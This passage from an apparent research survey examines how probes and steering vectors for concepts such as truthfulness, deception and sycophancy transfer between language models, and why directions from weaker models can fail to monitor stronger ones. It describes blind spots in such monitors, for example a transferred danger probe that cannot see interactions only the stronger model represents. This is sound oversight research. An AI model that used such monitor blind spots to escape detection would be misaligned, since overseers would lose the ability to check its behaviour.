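The mean difference is not always the better steering vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found the usual split for deception and high-stakes requests in Llama-3.1-8B, but the reverse for sycophancy, partly because of the data. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The mean difference separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less and invent more answers.

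### Why a good probe can steer badly

A probe can use anything that varies with the concept, whether or not the model's later layers use it for that concept. In the two-coordinate example, the adjusted probe (0.05, 1) detects the concept better than the mean difference (5, 1). Suppose the later layers use the first coordinate for the concept and the second for something else. A push along the probe then moves the first coordinate only about 5% as far as a push of the same length along the mean difference. Most of the push along the probe moves the second coordinate, which changes something unrelated and adds to the side effect.

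Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of this account, in which only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour:

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (strength of w / strength of Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

If a probe has a cosine of 0.25 with the mean difference and can be applied at 1.4 times the strength for the same side effects, it should steer about 35% as strongly as the mean difference (0.25 × 1.4). For truthfulness at λ = τ, this formula predicted 38% in Llama, 33% in Qwen and 33% in Gemma, and the measured values were 21%, 25% and 64%. It underestimates steering in Gemma because much of Gemma's mean difference neither detects nor steers. The formula also predicted which part of the family steers best in all six combinations of model and concept.

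The layer sweep gives more direct evidence that a model can carry information without using it for the behaviour. In Llama, truthfulness was almost as easy to read at layer 28, near the end of the model, as at layer 10. The best probe scored 0.937 at layer 28 and 0.946 at layer 10. But steering with the mean difference hardly affected the answer at layer 28, where its effect was 0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10.

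*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly small changes to the hidden state affect the output probabilities. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions, and the directions varied with the context. Moving the hidden state along mean differences had 26% more influence on the output than moving it along trained probes. Restricting probes to 128 influential directions for each concept improved steering by 17–118%, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had evidently gained a little accuracy from directions that barely affect the output.

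The way researchers fit a probe can make this worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved toward the second person's. The squared error was 13.7 with an unpenalised least-squares probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with a well-chosen ridge penalty, although the ridge probe fitted the birth years less closely. The unpenalised probe had put most of its weight on low-variance directions that the model does not use. The same thing happened in a tiny transformer for which they could list every possible input, so noise from a limited sample cannot be the only cause.

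### The same concepts moved between three models

Sadeghi and Becker used the ridge maps and transfer rules described earlier to test truthfulness and sentiment on all six ordered pairs of three models, for twelve cases in total. In each case, they compared the transferred probe with the target model's own probe, and the transferred mean difference with the target's own mean difference at the same level of side effects.

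They also tested a third concept, "unknown", on 4,000 trivia questions about entities of varying popularity. Each model gave six answers per question, and the concept counted as present if none was correct. For this concept, the steering effect is the rise in "I don't know" answers on uncertain errors. These are questions where the model gives a wrong answer, none of its five further attempts is correct, and at most two of them repeat the original answer.

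The table shows the share of native performance that each transferred direction kept.

| Source to target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | "Unknown", probe | "Unknown", steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% | 92% | 40% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
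| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% | 95% | 32% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 96% | 79% |

Steering kept less of its performance after transfer than probing did in 11 of the 12 truthfulness and sentiment cases and in all six cases for "unknown", where the gap was widest. Llama's own vector raised abstention on Llama's uncertain errors by 44 percentage points, while the vector transferred from Qwen raised it by 13. The probes transferred well even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions had no correct answer.

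Probes transfer better than steering vectors partly because the two are mapped differently. A transferred probe is in effect a regression on the source probe's scores, so it can use any combination of the target's hidden-state coordinates that predicts them. A steering vector is transferred through a map that predicts the target's whole hidden state, and this map contains no information about which directions affect the target's output. If the map shifts part of the vector into directions that the later layers do not use for the concept, that part adds little or nothing to the steering effect but can still disturb other predictions.

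In ten of the twelve cases, the transferred mean difference had a cosine of 0.53–0.81 with the target's own. If only the shared part steers the model and side effects allow both vectors to be applied equally strongly, the transferred vector should keep about 53–81% of the effect, which is close to most of the measured values. In the other two cases, the sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma kept 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector despite having cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with it. This is probably because most of Gemma's mean difference is unrelated to sentiment, so a vector can point away from it and still contain the part that affects sentiment.

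### How much the comparison can support

Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count retention of at least 80% as strong and retention below 50% as weak. Only one of the twelve cases, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, combined strong probe transfer with weak steering transfer. In two sentiment cases, both into Qwen, the probe and the steering vector both transferred strongly. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering retention was between 50% and 80%. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the result as a tendency. The twelve cases come from only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

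The percentages for probing and steering measure different things, and AUROC overstates how well the probes transfer because its values bunch up near 1. When probing is measured by the separation between the groups, the probes kept only 65–79%, and steering kept less than probing in nine of the twelve cases, down from eleven with AUROC. The gap remains in all six truthfulness cases but in only three of the six sentiment cases. For "unknown", where the native probes' AUROC is further below 1, the probes kept 82–92% of the separation, still more than steering kept in every case.

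Some of the steering loss may come from the maps and not from any difference in how the models use the concept. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, explaining 23–47% of the variation in hidden states on the sentiment texts and only 13–26% on the truthfulness texts. Steering also transferred worse for truthfulness, as we would expect if the maps caused part of the loss. The failed Greek vector in the previous section shows that a map can lose a direction that works in both models. Refitting the maps on unlabelled questions and reviews would help separate the two explanations. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with a Procrustes map, although it transferred probes about as well as the ridge map in ten of the twelve cases.

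All three models are similar in size, so the experiment does not show whether the gap grows in transfer from a weak model to a much stronger one.

### Validating a transferred direction

A high AUROC in the target model shows that a transferred direction ranks the labelled texts well, but not that adding the direction will change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker took truthfulness directions at λ = τ, where probes work best, and transferred them as steering vectors. These had only 15–56% of the effect of the target's own mean difference, far less than the AUROC of the transferred probes would suggest. Even in a single model, a probe's confidence does not predict which cases steering will change. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of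 steering on it.

Anyone who wants to steer with a transferred direction therefore has to test it by steering the target model, preferably comparing it with a random direction that has the same side effect. The random control matters because some answers change under almost any steering. In Qwen, a random direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 9 points, compared with 30 for the model's own "unknown" vector. The test should also include mistakes that the model makes consistently, since even the models' own vectors raised abstention by only 2–5 points on wrong answers that the models repeated in at least four of five attempts.

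AUROC is a suitable measure for a monitor that only has to detect a concept, as long as the test texts resemble the ones the monitor will face. A successful steering test can't replace AUROC, because Gemma's mean-difference vector steers truthfulness but hardly detects it.

Measuring whether a steering vector makes answers more truthful requires labels for which answers are true, but measuring its side effect on neutral text does not.

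## What a smaller model's directions leave out

Better maps and more varied anchor texts can repair some failed transfers, but they cannot add information that the source model lacks. This matters most when the source is smaller than the target, because the larger model usually has more dimensions and may also represent distinctions that the smaller one doesn't.

### The subspace limit

Hidden states have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B, so a linear map M from the smaller model to the larger is a matrix with 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns. Every steering vector M produces is a weighted sum of its columns, so these vectors all lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. M cannot reach the remaining dimensions of the larger model's hidden space, of which there are at least 1,280, regardless of the concept or the texts used to fit the map.

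Probes go through the downward map N, which has a matching limit. N has only 2,304 rows, so there are at least 1,280 independent directions v in the larger model for which Nv = 0. Moving a state along one of them changes the score of a transferred probe by

(Nᵀw)ᵀv = wᵀ(Nv) = 0

for every source probe w. A neural network used as the upward map could reach points outside the subspace, but it would still have only the small model's 2,304 numbers to compute them from.

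The smaller model's limited width may matter little in practice, since GPT-2 medium predicted text almost as well after its states had been mapped into the smaller model's space and back. Matching widths would not solve the problem, because a weak model can lack a concept even if it is as wide as the strong one.

### A missing coordinate

Suppose the texts are computer programs and the strong model's hidden state has three coordinates, (s, t, u). The coordinate s measures how dangerous the code looks when read line by line, t measures its length, and u measures danger or protection that comes only from interactions between distant parts of the program. A program is dangerous if s + u is above zero. The weak model cannot follow these interactions, so its state is (s, t).

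In the weak model, the probe for danger is w = (1, 0). The downward map N has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the transferred probe Nᵀw is (1, 0, 0). The correct probe is (1, 0, 1).

| Program | Strong state (s, t, u) | Correct score, s + u | Transferred score, s | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple A | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Simple B | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Simple C | (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | −1 | No |
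| Simple D | (−2, 1, 0) | −2 | −2 | No |
| Complex A | (−1, 4, 3) | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Complex B | (1, 5, 2) | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Complex C | (2, 4, −3) | −1 | 2 | No |
| Complex D | (−2, 5, 1) | −1 | −2 | No |

The transferred probe has an AUROC of 1 on the simple programs but only 0.5 on the complex ones, where it ranks two of the four pairs correctly. If people can label only the simple programs, no test they can run will reveal this failure.

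Comparing the transferred probe with a native one would not reveal the problem either. The strong model's own mean difference on the simple programs is (3, 0.5, 0), which also ignores u and also scores 0.5 on the complex programs. If u varied a little among the simple programs, training the native probe on enough labels could reveal that u matters. More labels would not help the transferred probe in this way, because its direction is computed from the weak model's states.

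Adding complex programs to the anchor texts would not help. The downward map is fitted to predict the weak model's state, which depends only on s and t, so least squares gives u no weight however much u varies. The Greek steering vector failed for a different reason. Both models had a working direction, but the map did not preserve it.

The size of the upward map's errors could give a partial warning without labels. If u is unrelated to s and t, the map predicts (s, t, 0), and its error is (0, 0, u). The error is zero on the simple programs and between 1 and 3 in size on the complex ones. A large error suggests that the strong model represents something the weak one does not, but it can't show whether that difference is relevant to danger. Real maps also leave much of the variation unexplained on ordinary text, so the warning would be noisy.

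When both models represent what the label depends on, a probe trained on the smaller model can do better in the larger model than in the smaller one, as Bakker and Louizos's probe did between two Llama models.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for something like u in AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program stronger than any human player. They found directions that contain information absent from human games, and four top grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples.

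### Moving a whole dictionary of features

A single probe tests one concept. A sparse autoencoder offers a broader test, because its dictionary covers thousands of features that a model uses. For a hidden state h_A in the smaller model, it computes

f = σ(E h_A + b) and ĥ_A = D f + b′

Here f lists how active each feature is, σ sets most entries to zero, and ĥ_A is the reconstructed state. Each row of E works as a probe for one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

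To use the autoencoder on a larger model, Chen and colleagues translate the larger model's state down, apply the autoencoder, and translate the result back up. With the maps N h_B + d and M h_A + c, the three steps collapse into one new autoencoder:

f = σ(E N h_B + E d + b) and ĥ_B = M D f + M b′ + c

The rows of E follow the rule for transferring probes, and the columns of D follow the rule for steering vectors.

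The table shows how well the autoencoders reconstruct states before and after transfer. A loss increase is the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the true state. The last column gives the larger model's loss increase when its states are mapped into the smaller model's coordinates and back without an autoencoder.

| Pair | Variance unexplained, smaller model | Variance unexplained, after transfer | Loss increase, smaller model | Loss increase, after transfer | Loss increase, maps only |
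|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the subspace limit. The last column suggests that this limit explains only a small part of them, at least for Pythia and GPT-2, because going through the smaller model's coordinates does far less damage than also using its dictionary. The translated states probably contain variation that no feature in the dictionary represents. They may also differ from the small model's real states in ways that the autoencoder handles poorly, so the loss doesn't directly measure missing concepts.

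The transferred dictionary is still a useful starting point. Chen and colleagues continued training it on the larger Pythia model's states. Even counting the computation used to fit the maps, it needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than a dictionary trained from random weights. They also found savings with GPT-2. The transferred features ended up closer to their starting directions than randomly initialized ones did, so many of the small model's features were already roughly right for the larger model.

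These savings don't include the computation used to train the small model's own autoencoder, which was about two thirds as much as a full training run on the larger model. The method therefore saves computation only for researchers who already have that autoencoder or want one for each model. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves.

### Which features transfer

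Chen and colleagues also asked which kinds of feature survive transfer. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in a set five times, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified a feature of the small model as structural if it was active in all versions of a sentence, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be. They classified the rest, such as a feature for food, as semantic.

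To measure transfer, they multiplied each feature's activity by its direct effect on the score of the token that came next. They did this for the original feature in the small model and the transferred one in the larger model, then correlated the two products across many tokens. A high correlation means that the feature contributes to similar predictions in both models.

For the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many transferring very well and many very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while their core structural features stay similar.

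The experiment cannot test that suggestion directly because it starts from the small model's features and never examines those that only the larger model has. Some semantic features may also have failed to transfer because their topics were rare in the text used to fit the maps. The division is still a concern for oversight, because concepts such as deception and harmful intent are semantic, and the average result for semantic features is weak evidence about any one of them.

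Probes built from a few features also transfer with mixed results. Chen and colleagues chose up to 50 features that best separated two classes in the small Pythia model, trained a probe on them, and applied it to the transferred features in the larger model. This worked on most of their eight datasets but failed on the ones about programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features, with labels and states from the larger model, recovered nearly all of the performance. The transferred features therefore still contained the relevant information in those two cases, but the probe weights learned on the small model didn't suit the larger one.

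Training one dictionary on several models at once avoids much of the loss. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters, and gave each model its own encoder and decoder but a shared list of features. During training, the features active in one model also had to reconstruct the other models' states for the same text. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate autoencoder per model.

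Ognev and colleagues reconstructed one model's states from another model's feature activities and explained about 75% of the variance. For all twelve ordered pairs of models, this was better than the best affine map between the raw states. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary, because the target's own state helped select the active features and set their overall scale.

The result suggests that models of similar size share most of the features that account for variance. It doesn't show what happens when one model is much stronger. A rare feature that matters only on difficult material adds little variance on ordinary text, so a dictionary could omit it and still score well.

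### Explanations from a smaller model

A researcher might also want to use a small model's interpretation tools to describe a larger model's hidden states in words. *VERS* tests this with the two networks that produced its steering vector. The first network writes an explanation of a hidden state, and the second rebuilds the state from that explanation alone, so the rebuilt state will usually lack whatever the explanation omits.

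For the larger models, the method maps a state down, explains it, rebuilds it and maps it back up. The table gives the share of variance that the final states recover on 10,000 web and chat positions, after scaling every state to length one.

| Starting state | Steps | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's state | Down and up, without text | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| 1.7B model's state, same text | Up by ridge map | 0.437 | 0.500 |
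| 1.7B model's state, same text | Up by neural network | 0.465 | 0.512 |
| Larger model's state | Down, explained, rebuilt, up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| 1.7B model's state, same text | Explained, rebuilt, up | 0.318 | 0.374 |

The two networks recover 0.632 on the 1.7B model's own states, so explanations are much less complete for the larger models. Most of that loss comes from the text, since the same maps keep 0.584 and 0.686 without the explanation step.

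The ridge row bears more directly on what the small model lacks. On the same text, the 1.7B model's states predict less than half of the variation in the 8B model's states and exactly half in the 30B model's. A neural network predicts only slightly more, so the main obstacle is not that the map is linear. Width is not the main obstacle either, at least for the 30B model, whose states have 2,048 entries, as many as the 1.7B model's. These figures do not measure the share of concepts that the small model is missing, because better maps might predict more and some of the unexplained variation may have no use.

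The last two rows are nearly equal. Explaining the larger model's state recovers only slightly more than explaining the smaller model's state for the same text, which suggests that the explanations mostly describe the text itself.

Another test was for information specific to the larger model. Given the same text, the two models differed in how likely they were to begin doubting their work at about 964 paragraph breaks in mathematical reasoning. If the explanations reflected each model's own state, they should differ in the same direction. They did so only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.09–0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07–0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how doubt in the explanations was scored.

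The translated states contained more of this signal than the explanations did. Measuring the states along the steering direction for doubt, without any text, gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.17. A person who relied on the explanations would therefore miss some information that survived the translation, in addition to whatever the map lost.

### When two models must be linearly related

Identifiability theorems establish what can be inferred about a model's hidden states from its outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, two models that make identical predictions must have linearly related final hidden states.

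Let f(x) be a model's final hidden state for text x and g(y) its output vector for token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose a second model, with states f* and output vectors g*, gives the same probabilities for every text. Dividing the probability of token a by that of token b removes the sum, and taking logarithms gives

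(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b)) · f*(x)

If both models have width m, choose m pairs of tokens and put the differences between their output vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L*. Then

Lᵀ f(x) = L*ᵀ f*(x), and so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L*ᵀ f*(x)

The same matrix converts the states for every text. The proof requires L and L* to be invertible, so the differences between output vectors must point in m independent directions (the diversity condition). This condition is easy to meet with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a width of a few thousand.

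The theorem assumes equal widths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends it to models of different widths. It separates the part of the final state that affects the predictions from the rest. If two models make identical predictions, the parts that affect those predictions have the same dimension and are linearly related. That dimension cannot exceed the smaller width, so a narrow model cannot exactly match a wide model whose predictions depend on more dimensions than the narrow model has.

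Real models never agree exactly, and close agreement between their predictions does not guarantee that a linear map relates their representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct a counterexample with two classifiers. The first arranges its classes around a circle, with each class's hidden states close to that class's output vector. The second uses the same circle but places the classes in a different order. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident, until each gives almost all the probability to the same correct class. Their predictions become nearly identical, but for some orders no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

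In the simulation, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the models' hidden states remained almost linearly unrelated throughout, with an average canonical correlation of about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training can produce milder versions of this. Nielsen and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the final layer. Trucks fell between cars and ships in one copy and between cars and horses in the other. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was 0.55. Two dimensions leave little room for arranging the classes, so rearrangements like this may be less common in language models. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar hidden states.

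Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of agreement that does give a guarantee. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If two models of equal width give similar logits to every token, including very unlikely ones, their final states must be close to linearly related. A small divergence between the probabilities gives a much weaker guarantee:

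(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × divergence

τ is the lowest probability that either model assigns to any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

This affects distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's predictions. In image experiments, students trained to match the teacher's probabilities lost concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher, while students trained to match its logits kept more of them. A student can therefore imitate its teacher's answers well and still be a poor source of concept directions for the teacher.

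The assumptions fail more fundamentally for transfer from a weak model to a strong one. A stronger model predicts differently by definition, and probably differs most on material that the weaker model handles badly, where these theorems do not guarantee a linear map. The theorems also cover only the final hidden state. Most of the transferred probes and steering vectors come from earlier layers, for which there is no comparable result.

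Evidence for approximate linear relations is more encouraging, but it mostly concerns models that resemble each other. Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained copies of a model came closer to a linear relation with more data, larger networks and longer training. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to states that agree only within a tolerance, and reports such near-agreement in existing pretrained models. However, it examines whether the same kind of model learns the same representation when trained again, and does not address whether a much weaker model would learn it too.

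### Why a weaker model may miss the more abstract levels

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of which structure models share and when. It assumes that language has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the upper levels and the vocabulary and grammar that express it at the lower levels. A sentence and its translation share the upper levels but differ in the lower ones.

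Doshi and colleagues built artificial languages with this structure. Each sentence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands by fixed rules into several symbols, and so on down to the visible tokens. Two languages use the same rules near the top and different rules near the bottom. They worked out how an ideal predictor would infer the hidden symbols and compared that predictor with small transformers trained on the sentences.

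With too little training data, a transformer learns the rules only up to a certain level of the hierarchy. If that level is below the part the languages share, the model's representations of a sentence and its translation have little similarity. With more data, the model learns higher levels, and the similarity grows in its middle layers. Models trained separately on each language also arrange sentences in similar ways.

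In the example with programs, u could be a symbol at a level the weak model has not learned. A map to a stronger model could still work well for everything below that level. The theory would then predict that a weak model's directions fail mainly for abstract concepts, including many that matter for oversight.

That prediction goes beyond the experiments. Doshi and colleagues varied the amount of training data rather than the size of the model, and they compared languages rather than weak and strong models. Natural language is also far less regular than the grammars they used.

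They also tested whether a similar arrangement lets a probe transfer without a map. They trained a probe for a shared hidden symbol on one language and applied it to the other within the same model. When the model's training data kept the languages apart, the probe transferred poorly however much data the model had seen, even though the arrangements became similar. Transfer required sentences that mixed the two languages, and the amount of data needed was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. Two separate language models have no such mixed training to align their coordinates.

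## Whether labels from a weak model can supervise a stronger one

A weak model cannot pass on a concept it lacks. Even if it has the concept, using it to oversee a stronger model takes four steps, and each depends on an assumption:

1. People label texts they understand. Their labels must be correct.
2. Researchers find a direction in the weak model that separates the labelled texts. It must follow the concept itself and not something that merely accompanies it in those texts.
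3. They fit a map on unlabelled anchor texts and translate the direction. The map must preserve it on hard texts as well as easy ones.
4. They apply the transferred probe in the strong model to texts people cannot judge. The distinction it draws must still match the truth there.

Researchers can check the map on hard texts without labels by running the texts through both models and comparing the transferred probe's scores with the original's. If the scores agreed perfectly, the transfer would be pointless, because researchers could just use the original probe in the weak model. For a concept that depends only on the text, transfer helps if the probe is more accurate in the strong model than in the weak one. Whether it can be depends on what the transferred probe takes from the weak model. For ridge maps, the strong model learns from the weak probe's scores, by the exact equivalence mentioned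 earlier.

### A ridge map trains the strong model on the weak probe's scores

Let xᵢ be the weak model's centred state for anchor text i and yᵢ the strong model's. Transferring a probe w uses the reverse map N, which predicts weak states from strong ones:

N = (Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ)(Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹

The transferred probe is therefore

Nᵀw = (Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀw) = (Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ = wᵀxᵢ is the weak probe's score for text i. The last expression is the ridge regression that predicts these scores from the strong model's states. The two procedures agree because a ridge solution is linear in its targets. Each row of N predicts one coordinate of the weak state, so adding up the rows with the probe's weights gives the same result as predicting the weighted sum directly.

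In an example with four anchors, converting a weak probe with the reverse map gives the same weights as fitting a strong probe to the weak probe's scores. Let the weak states be (2, 1), (−2, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the strong states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). With a ridge penalty of α = 2, the reverse map from strong to weak states has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.8), so it converts the weak probe (1, 1) into (1.5, 0.8). The weak probe's scores are 3, −3, 2 and −2. Predicting them from the strong states with the same penalty also gives weights of 6/4 = 1.5 and 8/10 = 0.8.

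A researcher who wants only one probe can skip the map and predict the scores directly from the strong model's states. Alpman and Altun tested this shortcut, called score distillation, on their 30 pairs of models. With 600 SQuAD sentences as anchors, mean-difference probes averaged an AUROC of 0.850 over the four main tasks with distillation and 0.846 with a ridge map. The small gap probably comes from the penalties, which they chose separately for the two methods.

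The identity does not hold for Procrustes maps, because changing one coordinate of the weak states can change the whole rotation. Which method did better depended on the anchors:

| Anchor texts | Procrustes, four tasks | Distillation, four tasks | Procrustes, TruthfulQA | Distillation, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD sentences | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.747 |
| Mixed prose, code, dialogue and languages | 0.880 | 0.867 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
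| Unlabelled texts from the task | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.870 |

Distillation uses only the variation in the weak probe's scores across the anchors. When the anchors are encyclopaedia sentences, a harmfulness probe's scores vary mostly for reasons unrelated to harm, so they provide little information about harm for training the strong model. When the anchors are prompts from the task, the scores vary with harm, and Procrustes no longer has an advantage.

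Transfer with a ridge map is a form of weak-to-strong supervision that trains a linear probe instead of fine-tuning the stronger model. Burns and colleagues also ran their experiments with linear probes and found the same general pattern as with fine-tuning.

### Which errors the strong model copies

Suppose the weak probe's score for each text is the correct score tᵢ plus an error eᵢ. The transferred probe then splits into two parts:

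(Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢtᵢ + (Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹ Σ yᵢeᵢ

The first part is the probe that correct scores would have produced. The second depends on how the errors relate to the strong model's states. If they are unrelated, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and with plenty of anchors the second part shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of anchors. Going from 600 anchors to 20,000 would cut it by a factor of almost six.

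If the strong model's states predict the errors, more anchors do not help. Suppose the weak probe scores confidently worded answers too highly, and the strong model has a direction c for confident wording, so that eᵢ = cᵀyᵢ. With no penalty, the second part equals c however many anchors there are, so the transferred probe reproduces the error in full.

Burns and colleagues demonstrated both cases using hidden states from a GPT-4-family model on SciQ science questions. Their weak supervisors were probes that used only the first k coordinates of a hidden state, while the student used all of them and so could imitate any supervisor exactly. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions, then used them to label another 13,000 for the student.

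The student hardly improved on these supervisors, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right. Burns and colleagues then made equally accurate labels by randomly flipping correct ones. A student trained on these labels became far more accurate than they were. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that read 300 coordinates. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had avoided learning the random errors but still reproduced the systematic ones.

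Real weak models fall between these extremes. In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to imitate. In an experiment closer to probe transfer, Burns and colleagues labelled 40,000 photographs with AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, and trained linear probes on two much better networks that had learned without labels. The probe on the first network reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. On the second, stronger network, the figures were 64.2% and 74.9%. The probe on the stronger network therefore gained more over AlexNet, but this was a smaller share of the gain from correct labels (42%, compared with 58%).

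*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which the strong model's features emphasise the direction that determines the correct label more than the weak model's do. In this setting, the strong model can fit the weak labels perfectly, including their errors, and still classify new examples correctly. This holds even when the weak labels are barely better than guesses, provided there are enough of them. In Burns and colleagues' SciQ test, the weak model's features were a subset of the strong model's, which may be why the strong model did so much worse.

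Researchers usually choose a probe's ridge penalty by how well the probe predicts the weak model on held-out texts, which favors copying any error the strong model can predict. Burns and colleagues found a similar problem in fine-tuning. Strong models often learned the task before they learned the weak model's mistakes, and stopping training at the best point according to correct labels recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap than stopping according to weak labels. Researchers need correct labels to identify the better stopping point.

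A linear probe may also miss some of the information in the strong model. On a subset of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate, while fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first, then training a probe on correct ones, gave 78%. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract with a linear probe, but finding the probe's direction still required correct labels.

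### From 1 billion parameters to 70 billion

Bakker and Louizos found the largest improvement from moving a probe to a stronger model, between two Llama models on MMLU questions. The labels were the correct options, regardless of what the models would choose. They also tested a model of intermediate size. The table gives the AUROC for every combination, averaged over several dataset sizes and numbers of anchors.

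| Probe trained on | Applied to 1B | Applied to 8B | Applied to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B model | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B model | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe is mediocre in its own model, but in the 70B model it achieves 97% of the native probe's margin above chance. Applying the probe to the small model's activations on the same questions would give far worse results. Transfer in the other direction, into the 1B model, fails. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the features the small model uses stay informative in larger models, while probes from larger models rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

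This transfer used relative representations, so the ridge identity does not apply, but something similar may be happening. If we replace the angles the probes used with cosines, the transferred probe's direction is a weighted sum of the target model's anchor states. If the weights tend to have one sign for questions whose correct answer is A and the other sign for B, they act as rough labels, and the sum resembles the 70B model's mean difference computed from those labels. Mistakes in individual weights would then partly cancel, as random label errors do.

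The weights may also have transferred some correct labels directly. Bakker and Louizos drew the anchors from the probe's training questions. Because a question is more similar to itself than to any other, its correct label can influence the weight of its own anchor, even if the 1B model cannot answer the question. Keeping the anchors out of the probe's training set would show how much this contributes.

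The experiment also made supervision easier than it would be in practice. Besides using correct labels for hard questions, Bakker and Louizos used only one model family and chose questions whose answers people already know.

A more realistic test would train the small model's probe only on easy questions and score it in the large model on hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried the equivalent within single models, using correct labels. Models fine-tuned on easy chess puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, than models without that training. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, although including harder examples generally helped.

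### Why not label the strong model's states directly?

Researchers who have the labelled texts can run them through the strong model and train a native probe. They then need neither a map, which might lose the direction, nor a weak probe, which might introduce errors.

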